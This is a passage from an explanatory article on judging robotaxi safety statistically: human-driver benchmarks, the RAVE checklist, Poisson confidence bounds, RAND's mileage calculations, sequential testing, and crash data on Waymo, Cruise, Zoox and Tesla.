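| Ride-hailing drivers | Whether it is safer than the person who would otherwise drive the passenger | One study in San Francisco, with data from 2016 to 2018 |

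Waymo's NIEON reference model represents a driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the developing conflict. People aren't always in that state, and nobody knows how many miles they drive in it, so the model has no crash rate. Waymo uses it to judge how well its software avoids collisions. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues) describes tests in which another road user creates a sudden conflict and the car must take urgent evasive action. Such tests can show whether the car handles an emergency as well as an attentive person would, but not how often it gets into one.

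Comparing self-driving cars with new cars driven by people helps separate the effect of the driver from that of the vehicle. Average traffic includes many old cars, while Waymo's fleet consists of recent models, so some of Waymo's advantage may come from better safety equipment that a human driver could also buy. The reinsurer Swiss Re has worked with Waymo on a comparison with new cars, using claims for damage and injury to other people.

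Ride-hailing drivers are the closest match for a robotaxi because they make the same kinds of trips for the same kinds of customers. In 2023, Carol Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) published a benchmark based on 5.6 million miles of ride-hailing in San Francisco. They built it because public mileage data describe driving environments in less detail than crash data do, according to UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023). The study left out some roads with speed limits above 35 mph.

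Cruise reported that these drivers had a collision at least once every 20,000 miles, or more than 50 per million miles. That is over eight times the police-reported rate for San Francisco County, probably because the researchers could count collisions that nobody reported to the police. The study is therefore a suitable comparison for self-driving cars, which must report even minor collisions. But it covers one city in one period, and Cruise and its owner, General Motors, supported the research that Cruise then used to judge its own fleet. Waymo says no public data exist for comparing crash rates with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

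### The objection to the average driver

The usual objection to a benchmark of all drivers is that drunk and reckless people raise the average crash rate, so a machine could do better than the average and still be worse than most drivers. Suppose 2 percent of all miles are driven drunk or recklessly, with 20 crashes per million miles, and the rest are driven with 1 crash per million. The average is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.38 crashes per million miles. A machine with a rate of 1.2 is 13 percent better than that average. It is also 20 percent worse than the careful drivers who account for 98 percent of the miles, and a sober passenger has good reason to care about that.

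The reply is that the machine replaces the driving people actually do, including drunk driving. If it took over all the miles in this example, crashes would fall by 13 percent. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare the machine either with how people drive on average or with how well a person could drive. They defend using the average partly because researchers can calculate it quickly from existing records, but they add that beating it does not by itself make a fleet safe.

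The reply assumes that the machine replaces a representative mix of miles, but a taxi service may not. In the example, the machine would raise crashes on the miles it replaces by 20 percent if every passenger would otherwise have driven carefully, and cut them by 94 percent if every passenger would otherwise have driven drunk. Waymo's many late-night trips suggest that it replaces some drunk driving, but some of those passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober driver, and Waymo's crash comparison can't show how many.

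Waymo's injury crash rate is 82 percent below the human average, so careful drivers would have to crash at less than a fifth of the average rate to match it. Drunk, distracted and reckless drivers would then have to account for more than four-fifths of all crashed vehicles. That is hard to believe, because when a drunk driver hits a careful one, the careful driver's vehicle is counted too. The objection that bad drivers inflate the average would be much harder to answer for a machine only 10 or 20 percent better than that average.

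### The RAVE checklist

Because many benchmarks are defensible, readers need to know which choices a study made and why. In January 2024, researchers from industry, insurance and universities met for two days in Washington, DC, to discuss how to compare the crash rates of self-driving cars and human drivers well. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), which came out of that meeting, makes fifteen recommendations for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE). They are meant to improve individual studies and to help people outside the field judge the research as a whole.

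Seven of the fifteen authors worked for companies developing self-driving vehicles (Waymo, Cruise and Torc Robotics), so these companies had a large part in writing the rules for judging their own products. The other eight came from IIHS, the insurers Swiss Re and If, and universities and research institutes in the US, Sweden and Germany.

The checklist's recommendations cover the validity of the comparison, openness about data and methods, and the conclusions a researcher may draw. To account for differences in driving conditions, it recommends identifying the factors that affect crash risk, then checking how much exposure to them differs between the machine and the human drivers. Darkness raises crash risk, for instance, but needs no correction if both sides drive the same share of their miles in the dark. Where exposure differs, a researcher can drop the unmatched driving, reweight one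 side, or compare the two separately in each condition.

When a bias remains, the authors advise researchers to test how much it matters or to make choices that understate the self-driving car's safety. Teoh and colleagues made such a choice when they couldn't decide whether a Waymo crash was serious enough for a police report, and counted every doubtful case against Waymo.

The checklist requires matching the units and accounting for differences in crash reporting, but only recommends accounting for differences in driving conditions. The invented machine with 95 percent easy miles could therefore pass that last item without reweighting. A separate item requires reasonable, conservative choices, which should rule out the misleading comparison, but a reviewer could apply it only if the operator disclosed how many of its miles were on easy and hard roads.

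## How many miles are enough: confidence bounds on rare events

Even when a comparison counts the same kinds of crashes for the fleet and for human drivers, and its benchmark suits the fleet's roads, the result may be due to chance if the fleet has driven too little. The distance the fleet needs to drive depends on how rare the crashes are and how much its crash rate differs from the human rate.

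### The Poisson model

Statisticians usually describe counts of rare events with the Poisson distribution. If a driver would have λ crashes on average over some distance, the chance of having exactly *k* of them is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

Here *e* is about 2.718, and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k* (0! is 1). With an average of three crashes, the chance of none is 5.0 percent, of one 14.9 percent, of two 22.4 percent and of three 22.4 percent. That leaves 35 percent for four or more, the figure given earlier for the invented fleet's four suburban crashes.

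The standard deviation of a Poisson count, a measure of its typical scatter, is the square root of its average. It is about 58 percent of the average when the average is 3 crashes, 10 percent when it is 100, and 1 percent when it is 10,000. A study's precision therefore depends on how many crashes it counts, and driving more miles improves precision only by adding crashes to the count.

The Poisson model assumes that events are independent, that they don't happen simultaneously, and that their expected number grows in proportion to distance (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*). If software updates change a fleet's rate from one release to the next, the total count still follows a Poisson distribution, and the result describes the average rate over all releases.

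Clustered events are a bigger problem. One crash can kill three people, so deaths are not independent, and the model fits fatal crashes better than deaths. A fault that made many cars crash on the same day would also violate the assumption of independence, making the calculated intervals too narrow.

### A fleet with no deaths yet

Suppose a fleet has driven a long way without a death. Let *F* be the chance of a death in any one mile, and R = 1 − F the chance of getting through that mile without one. The chance of *n* miles in a row without a death is R^n. To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is no worse than *F*, the fleet must drive so far that a machine with rate *F* would get through without a death only 1 − C of the time. Setting R^n equal to 1 − C and solving for *n* gives:

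n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

When *F* is tiny, ln(R) is almost exactly −F. For 95 percent confidence, ln(0.05) is −3.00, so the distance is about 3 divided by the rate. This "rule of three" matches the Poisson figure above, where a driver who averages three crashes has none 5 percent of the time. At the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is 275 million miles.

The required distance depends on the confidence level and the human rate. Car makers sometimes accept 50 percent confidence for components, which would cut the distance to 64 million miles, while 99 percent would raise it to 422 million. The distance is 217 million miles at the 2021 human rate of 1.38 and 294 million at the rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026.

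A machine no safer than people would pass the test at most one time in twenty. This does not mean that a machine that passes has a 95 percent chance of being safer than people.

A single death ends a test that allows none. A fleet that planned from the start to allow one death would need 435 million miles, and one that planned to allow two would need 578 million. Both distances come from the same Poisson formula, adding the chances of each allowed number of deaths, including zero. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates the extra miles needed after a death when a company also counts its earlier engineering evidence.

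### RAND's calculation of 2016

The best-known use of these formulas is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In it, Kalra and Paddock considered whether test driving could show that self-driving cars were safe before the public used them. By 2015, the 55 cars in Google's project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, usually with a trained operator ready to take over, and had been in 11 crashes.

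Two of those crashes injured someone. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or about one per 1.3 million miles. A count of two is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 over the same distance, so the injury rate of Google's cars could have been anywhere from about a quarter of the human rate to seven times that rate.

Kalra and Paddock calculated the distance needed for three different claims, all at 95 percent confidence.

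| What the fleet must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

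The first row is the failure-free formula.

The second row concerns precision. If a fleet has *x* events, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly x ± 1.96√x, because a normal distribution has 95 percent of its values within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The margin is 1.96 ÷ √x as a share of the count. For a margin of 20 percent, *x* must be (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or 96 events. At the human death rate, a fleet would be expected to drive 8.8 billion miles before recording 96 deaths.

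The third row compares the machine with people. Let *H* be the human death rate per mile and *A* the fraction by which the machine's rate is lower, here 0.2. Over *n* miles people would have H × n deaths and the machine (1 − A) × H × n, so the gap is A × H × n. For 95 percent confidence that the machine is better, the gap must exceed 1.645 standard deviations of the machine's count. The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because the test is for a difference in one direction only. The gap reaches that size after 5 billion miles.

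But 5 billion miles would be a poor plan. Chance would push the machine's count above its average about half the time, and the study would then miss a difference that really exists. The chance of detecting a real difference is the study's *statistical power*, here only 50 percent. Raising it to 80 percent takes another 0.842 standard deviations:

n = (1 − A) ÷ A² × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ H

With A = 0.2 this gives 11.3 billion miles. Human drivers would have about 124 deaths over that distance and the machine about 99, with a standard deviation of 10.

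Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph, or 21.9 million miles a year. That fleet would need 12.5 years to support the first claim about deaths, 400 years for the second and more than 500 for the third. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies.

Their table counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles. Using the national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles reduces the 65 million miles in the last row to about 37 million.

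They also pointed out that answering an easier question would take fewer miles. Suppose regulators wanted to show only that a machine was no more than 10 percent worse than people, and it was actually 20 percent better. The gap to detect would then be 30 percent of the human rate instead of 20, and the distance required would fall from 11.3 billion miles to about 5 billion.

### Larger fleets and a larger difference

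Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it covers in about five weeks what RAND's hypothetical fleet would have covered in a year. Its 271 million driverless miles through June 2026 almost equal the 275 million in the first cell of RAND's table.

The difference to be measured has changed even more. In the formula, the distance depends on (1 − A) ÷ A², which is 380 for a fleet 5 percent safer than human drivers, 20 for one 20 percent safer and 0.31 for one 80 percent safer. A fleet 80 percent safer would therefore need one sixty-fourth as many miles as one 20 percent safer.

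The normal approximation is unreliable when crashes are few, so the next table uses exact Poisson probabilities. For each case, it gives the shortest distance at which a study has 95 percent confidence and at least 80 percent power. The first three human rates are Waymo's benchmarks, and the death rate is RAND's national figure.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Machine 20% safer | 50% safer | 80% safer |
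|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 37 million miles | 5.2 million | 1.7 million |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 87 million | 12 million | 3.9 million |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 670 million | 93 million | 30 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 13 billion | 1.8 billion | 580 million |

In 2016 Susan Paddock, quoted in Automotive Fleet's *New testing methods urged for self driving cars*, said that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety. That is still true for deaths, but it is true for injuries only if self-driving cars are not much safer than human drivers. At Waymo's present rate, a fleet would have about 7 injury crashes in 10 million miles, compared with about 38 for human drivers.

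RAND's conclusion, which concerned proof of safety before release, still holds. Waymo gathered most of its miles while carrying paying passengers, so the evidence on serious injuries came after the public had begun to take the risk. A new company with 50 test cars is in about the same position as Google was in 2016.

Kalra and Paddock also wrote that a machine's performance becomes harder to assess as it improves. Its own crash rate does become harder to estimate, because a safer machine has fewer crashes to count. At Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes, a fleet would need to drive about 8.7 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20 percent. But as the machine improves, it becomes easier to show that its rate is below the human one.

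### Three crashes where people would have had 58

Waymo's record on serious injuries shows that a small number of crashes can still support a firm comparison. Waymo reports 94.82 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its human benchmark over 271.3 million miles, a difference it rounds to 55 crashes. These figures are consistent with 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance.

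The normal approximation fails for a count as small as three crashes. It gives 3 ± 3.4, a range that starts below zero. The exact method uses the Poisson formula directly and gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.62 to 8.77 crashes. Three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5 percent of the time if the true average were 8.77, and three or more would happen only 2.5 percent of the time if it were 0.62.

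The upper limit is 14 times the lower one, so Waymo's rate is poorly known. But even the upper limit of 8.77 crashes is far below the human benchmark of 58. If that benchmark is exactly right, the reduction is between 85 and 99 percent.

The human benchmark is also an estimate, and Kalra and Paddock warned that allowing for this would require more miles. In practice the effect is tiny, because most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller crash count. If the human data covered only as many miles as Waymo's and contained 58 crashes, Waymo would have 3 of the 61 total crashes. If the two drivers were equally safe, each crash would be equally likely to belong to either one. The exact confidence interval for Waymo's share of the crashes reaches up to 13.7 percent, which corresponds to a reduction in crash rate of at least 84.1 percent. With ten times as many human miles, that minimum would be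 84.8 percent, and with unlimited human miles it would be 84.9 percent.

Using an older count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, Waymo reports that its reduction in crashes relative to human drivers would have been statistically significant even if the human benchmark had covered only 10 million miles. Beyond 100 million benchmark miles, the confidence interval hardly changed.

More human data would not correct an error that affects all of it, such as a wrong mileage estimate. If the true human rate were half the benchmark, human drivers would have had 29 serious crashes, and the guaranteed reduction would fall from 85 percent to 70. Missing some of Waymo's serious crashes matters about as much. If police reports later showed that three more crashes were serious, the upper limit for Waymo's count would rise to 13.1 and the guaranteed reduction would be 77 percent.

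The comparison is much weaker in single cities. Waymo's page lists a reduction of 100 percent in each of three cities where its cars had no serious-injury crash. When the count is zero, the upper limit of a 95 percent interval is 3.69 crashes. (The rule of three gives 3.00 because it places all of the 5 percent risk of error on one side.)

| City | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Highest Waymo rate compatible with the record |
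|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 10.1 | 0 | 37% of the human rate |
| Austin | 3.6 | 0 | About the human rate |
| Atlanta | 1.9 | 0 | Nearly twice the human rate |

Waymo had earlier announced the Atlanta result at 5.4 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes on average. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 30 percent chance of having none over that distance.

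### Deaths

RAND's formula gives too short a distance for a machine that is 80 percent safer than people. With A = 0.8 and a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it gives 177 million miles. Over that distance, people would have 1.9 deaths on average and the machine 0.4. Even the best possible result, no deaths, could not show with 95 percent confidence that the machine is safer, because a machine no safer than people would achieve it 14 percent of the time.

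An exact test fixes the number of deaths it will tolerate and then finds the distance.

| Deaths allowed | Miles needed for 95% confidence | Chance that a machine 80% safer than people passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 55% |
| 1 | 435 million | 75% |
| 2 | 578 million | 87% |

Kalra and Paddock's test requires 275 million miles without a death, and even an excellent self-driving system would fail it almost half the time. The shortest test with at least 80 percent power requires about 580 million miles.

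At the national rate, human drivers would have had about 3.0 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo would have fallen just short of 95 percent confidence that its rate is lower. At 4 million miles a week, it would reach 580 million miles about a year and a half after June 2026. The national rate is only a rough guide because fatal crash rates vary widely between cities. If the death rate in a fleet's cities is half the national rate, the required distance doubles.

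Waymo says it doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference. It has published human benchmarks for fatal crashes and plans to make the comparison once its power calculations show that it could detect a difference. Until then, it counts deaths under "serious injury or worse".

Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together. If it counted only serious injuries, a car whose crashes killed people instead of injuring them would look safer than it is. But three serious crashes in total cannot show how a fleet compares with human drivers on deaths alone, since they would have had about three deaths over the same miles.

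Waymo also cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes human drivers cause now, but it can't show whether the software would cause new kinds.

### Looking at the data again and again

All these calculations assume that someone chooses the distance in advance and looks at the result once, but fleets report results repeatedly. Waymo's release notes (2025) list six releases of its safety data between September 2024 and September 2025, and others have followed. Each release adds miles to the same record.

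Extending a test each time a machine fails gives it more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a machine is exactly as safe as human drivers, and its maker plans to drive it 275 million miles without a death. If someone dies, the maker extends the test to 435 million miles and allows one death. If the machine fails again, the maker extends the test to 578 million miles and allows two. The machine has a 5 percent chance of passing each test taken alone, but a 9.4 percent chance of passing at least one of the three. With unlimited extensions, it would almost certainly pass eventually.

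Betschinske and colleagues describe this problem, which statisticians call optional stopping, in tests of automatic emergency brakes. Under the fixed test, a maker whose system fails may not extend the drive and must start again from zero.

Sequential tests allow continuous checking by setting a stricter threshold from the start. The classic version, by the statistician Abraham Wald, compares two specific rates. For a fleet, one could be the human rate and the other a rate 80 percent lower. After each mile, the tester calculates how much more likely the record would be at the lower rate. If the fleet has had *k* deaths where people would have had *h*, that ratio is:

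0.2^k × e^(0.8 × h)

Each death divides the likelihood ratio by five, and each mile without a death raises it slightly. For a 5 percent false positive rate and 80 percent power, the tester declares the machine safer when the ratio reaches 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16 and abandons the claim when it falls to 0.20 ÷ 0.95 = 0.21. Between those values, the fleet keeps driving.

With RAND's human death rate as the benchmark, the earliest possible success comes after 318 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million in the fixed test. Each death adds 185 million miles to the requirement. Two deaths within the first 190 million miles would end the test in failure. The extra 43 million miles allow daily checks while keeping the risk of a false success at about 5 percent.

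One weak point of the test is the choice of the second rate. If the tester sets it only 20 percent below the human rate, the earliest possible success moves from 318 million miles to almost 1.3 billion. Betschinske and colleagues considered the choice of this rate arbitrary in one published proposal for driver assistance. The proposal set it worse than the acceptable rate, which shortened the drive but removed the guarantee that bad systems would rarely pass. Bayesian methods, which update a stated prior belief, handle repeated looks at the data differently, but Betschinske and colleagues note that statisticians still dispute whether these methods solve the problem.

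Repeated checks of the data can't explain Waymo's overall result on serious injuries. The fleet had three serious-injury crashes, and human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance. With three crashes, the sequential test would declare the fleet safer once the human figure reached 9.5. The reduction was already 92 percent when Waymo reported on 170 million miles.

Waymo's results for a single city or type of crash are more vulnerable to false positives, because it publishes so many of them. It sorts crashes into 11 types and reports several levels of severity in five cities. If its cars had the same crash risk as human drivers in 20 comparisons, one on average would still look significantly different at the 95 percent level.

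Changing the measures between looks at the data creates a similar risk. In June 2025, Waymo removed police-reported crashes from its main page and added serious injuries. It explained that police in California systematically miss crashes that only damage property, which makes the state hard to compare with others. The reason is sound, and the police-reported comparison stayed in the downloadable files. But Waymo made the change after seeing the data, whereas its fatal-crash benchmarks were public before it had enough miles to use them.

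## What the records of driverless fleets show

Waymo is the only company that regularly publishes both the miles and the crashes of its driverless fleet, so most of what researchers know about driverless crash rates comes from its cars. As of late November, its latest figures were those released on September 24, which run through June 2026. Over 271.3 million miles, its cars had about 183 crashes in which someone was hurt, compared with about 1,024 expected at the human benchmark rate. That is 82 percent fewer, with a range of 79 to 85 percent when only chance is taken into account. Airbag crashes were also 82 percent fewer, and crashes with a serious injury or death were 95 percent fewer.

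These figures cover surface streets in five metropolitan areas. They exclude freeways, where Waymo says it has too few miles to compare, and Houston, Dallas and Nashville, where it also carries passengers. Analysts have also objected that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). This restriction limits how far the result extends, but it doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the human benchmark comes from the same cities and is weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives.

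### Five cities

| Area | Million miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 77% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 84% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 77% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 90% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 92% |

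Waymo's injury rate varies fairly little, from 0.52 to 0.86, while the human benchmark more than triples between Phoenix and San Francisco. The reduction in each city therefore depends more on the benchmark than on Waymo's rate.

The airbag results are probably more reliable than the injury results. Human drivers' injury rate in San Francisco is 3.4 times their rate in Phoenix, but their airbag rate is only 1.5 times as high. Some of the gap between these ratios is real, because San Francisco has many pedestrians and cyclists, and hitting one seldom sets off an airbag. Some of it may come from how readily local police record minor injuries.

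A pooled record can hide a recent decline in safety, and subtracting one release's totals from the next gives a rough check. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reported 707 fewer injury crashes through March 2026, also an 82 percent reduction. If Waymo didn't revise the benchmark between releases, its cars had about 28 injury crashes in the roughly 50 million miles from April to June, and human drivers would have had about 160. Because the published figures are rounded, the reduction for those three months could be anywhere from 80 to 86 percent, so the newest miles look much like the older ones.

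Waymo also says that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries, counting one injured person for each crash avoided. "At least" is too strong, because the 841 includes Waymo's correction for human crashes that were never reported to the police. If the benchmark used only crashes in police records, the same calculation would give about 513.

### Intersections and rear-end crashes

The table compares the number of Waymo crashes of each type with the number its benchmark predicts for human drivers over the same miles.

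| Crash type | Injury crashes: human / Waymo | Change | Airbag crashes: human / Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 / 15 | −96% | 241 / 12 | −95% |
| Rear-end | 169 / 88 | −48% | 57 / 34 | −41% |
| Pedestrian | 93 / 7 | −93% | – | – |
| Single vehicle | 72 / 2 | −97% | 54 / 0 | −100% |
| Sideswipe and other lateral | 68 / 12 | −82% | 23 / 3 | −87% |
| Cyclist | 65 / 9 | −86% | – | – |
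| After an earlier collision | 55 / 23 | −59% | 30 / 19 | Not significant |
| Motorcycle | 43 / 8 | −82% | – | – |
| Head-on | – | – | 13 / 9 | Not significant |

Intersections account for 389 of the 841 injury crashes avoided. The result has also persisted as the fleet has grown. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025. It had already found 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent fewer airbag crashes there (76 to 98 percent). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

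The rate of rear-end crashes improved much less, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS studied Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91 percent below that of human drivers. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 13 times, a rate 40 percent below the human one, though the confidence interval just reaches no difference. If abrupt braking by Waymo's cars were causing many of these crashes, this rate should be above the human one, and it probably isn't.

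The airbag figures fit the same explanation. An airbag deployed in Waymo's own car 0.05 times per million miles, 95 percent below the human rate of 1.06. In more than four-fifths of Waymo's airbag crashes, airbags deployed only in another vehicle, compared with about a third for human drivers. In a rear-end crash, the airbags that deploy are usually those of the car that hits the one in front.

The results for cyclists show why the longer record matters. Teoh and colleagues counted three Waymo crashes with cyclists in 50 million miles, 19 percent above the human rate. Their interval ran from 62 percent below the human rate to 3.7 times as high, so they couldn't have detected even a large benefit or harm. Waymo's longer record has nine injury crashes with cyclists, where the benchmark predicts 65.

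### Insurance claims

Crash reports depend on what companies and police write down. Insurance claims are a separate measure because they come from people seeking payment. Researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers, matched by zip code. Their first study covered 3.8 million miles. Waymo had 76 percent fewer claims for property damage and none for bodily injury, according to Waymo.

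Their second study covers 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers, according to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86 and 90 percent when the researchers compared Waymo with human drivers of recent cars, from model years 2018 to 2021.

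Comparing the two sets of percentages shows roughly how much newer cars help. If Waymo's property claim rate is 12 percent of the average driver's and 14 percent of the rate for newer cars, then the rate for newer cars is about 86 percent of the average. For injury claims the figure is 80 percent. Both figures are rough because the published numbers are rounded, but they suggest that buying a recent car cuts a person's claims by perhaps 15 to 20 percent. Most of Waymo's advantage must come from something other than the age of its cars.

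Liability claims also reflect who was responsible, which crash counts leave out. When someone runs into a stopped robotaxi, the claim normally goes to that driver's insurer. This may be why the reduction in injury claims (92 percent) is larger than the reduction in injury crashes (82 percent). But people may be quicker to claim against a large company than against another driver, which would make Waymo look worse, and a company that settles small matters itself might keep some of them out of the data. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the analysis, because insurers don't publish their claims files.

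### The IIHS study

The most useful check on Waymo's figures comes from IIHS, because its researchers don't work for Waymo and built their comparison differently. Teoh and colleagues took all 1,692 federal reports on automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024 and found that they described 977 separate incidents. They kept 736 after removing those that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate arm hitting a car.

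Waymo adds estimated unreported crashes to the human count. Teoh and colleagues instead removed crashes that a person wouldn't have reported from the self-driving count. They read the companies' accounts of the crashes and asked, for each one, whether "a reasonable person" would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each answer. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted both.

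Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car with no driver. The fleet had driven 50 million driverless miles, so its rate was 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same four areas had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with an interval of 60 to 75 percent. Its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. Neither comparison includes freeways.

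| Area | Waymo's crashes | Waymo per million miles | Human drivers per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% or +4%, depending on rounding |

The Austin result means very little, because two crashes in 555,000 miles are compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, with 84 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

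The human rate of 4.06 also weights the four areas by the miles people drive in each. Most of those miles are in Phoenix and Los Angeles, whereas Waymo drove a third of its miles in San Francisco. Weighting the four human rates by Waymo's miles instead gives 3.84, which changes the reduction from 68 percent to 67.

The result depends more on the researchers' judgment of which crashes a person would report. Jang used a language model to apply a similar written standard to nearly the same crashes and kept 27 percent of them, while Teoh and colleagues kept 22 percent. Raising Waymo's count in that proportion gives about 1.6 crashes per million miles, 61 percent below the rate for human drivers. Waymo would have matched human drivers if 203 of its 372 driverless crashes had been serious enough for a police report. Teoh and colleagues found 64 that were, including the doubtful cases.

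IIHS found no fatal crashes over the 50 million miles. Human drivers in those areas would have been in about one over the same distance, so this is not evidence that the driverless cars have a higher or lower fatal crash rate.

### Why San Francisco looks so different

IIHS reports that Waymo has 35 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, counting every crash a person would report to the police. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer, counting only crashes with injuries. These different definitions explain much of the gap. When Teoh and colleagues counted only injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo had 0.31 per million miles and human drivers had 1.27, so Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower. That figure is based on five crashes and is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 43 to 92 percent.

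The mix of human crashes suggests why the broader count makes human drivers look so good in the San Francisco area. There, 53 percent of police-reported crashes involved an injury, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix, where the law sets a damage threshold of $300. Bay Area police probably record few crashes that only damage property, which lowers the human rate and leaves Waymo's unchanged. This is a more likely explanation than drivers there hurting someone in nearly twice as large a share of their collisions.

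The remaining difference, between 76 and 90 percent, comes mainly from the benchmark. Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Without its correction for unreported crashes, it would be about 4.56, still 3.6 times the IIHS figure. IIHS based its benchmark on the whole urbanized area, and Waymo based its on the county, with reweighting. The two also count Waymo's own crashes differently. Waymo includes every crash with an alleged injury, while IIHS left out some, such as those in which a person complained of pain but then left the scene.

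Waymo's benchmark is the closer match for a passenger deciding how to cross San Francisco, because it covers the streets they would travel on. The IIHS figure is better read as a cautious lower bound.

### Fleets that publish no mileage

Other operators of driverless cars publish little or no mileage data, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. They want the federal government to require operators to report mileage by month, place and type of operation. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in its release that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" as fleets expand.

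Teoh and colleagues judged 50 of the 141 crashes involving Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, serious enough for a police report. That is 35 percent, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's crashes. Of those 50, 41 happened with no driver in the car, including 32 in San Francisco. Human drivers would have 32 such crashes in about 13 million miles at the rate IIHS used for the area, or in about 4 million miles at the much higher rate for the streets where Waymo drives. Cruise's published mileage is too patchy to settle whether its cars did better or worse than human drivers at either rate.

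*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares Waymo and Cruise using their filings with California regulators. The data cover about a million driverless miles from Waymo and three-quarters of a million from Cruise, all in San Francisco and early in the history of both services. The paper counts even minor contacts as crashes. Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often than Waymo's, while automated cars with a safety driver on board crashed about as often as human drivers.

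Cruise's record ended in October 2023, when the company took its driverless cars off the road because of a single crash. Another vehicle had thrown a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged the person and probably made the injuries worse. NHTSA later reached a consent order with the company because Cruise had not fully reported the crash.

Zoox had 53 crashes in the IIHS data, ten of them serious enough for a police report. None of the ten was a driverless crash by the researchers' definition, so they can't show how Zoox's cars perform without a driver.

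Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, after the period IIHS studied. At first an employee rode in the front passenger seat, so a crash rate from those rides would partly reflect that person's vigilance. Anyone estimating a rate from Tesla's federal crash reports must also guess the miles driven, and the assumptions they choose can make the cars look better or worse than human drivers. Suppose a company reports 12 crashes, and outsiders think its cars have driven between 1 and 3 million miles. The rate is then 4 to 12 per million miles, worse than the national human rate of 3.3. If only 22 percent of the 12 crashes were serious enough for a police report, as in the IIHS data, the rate is 0.9 to 2.6, which is better than the human rate.

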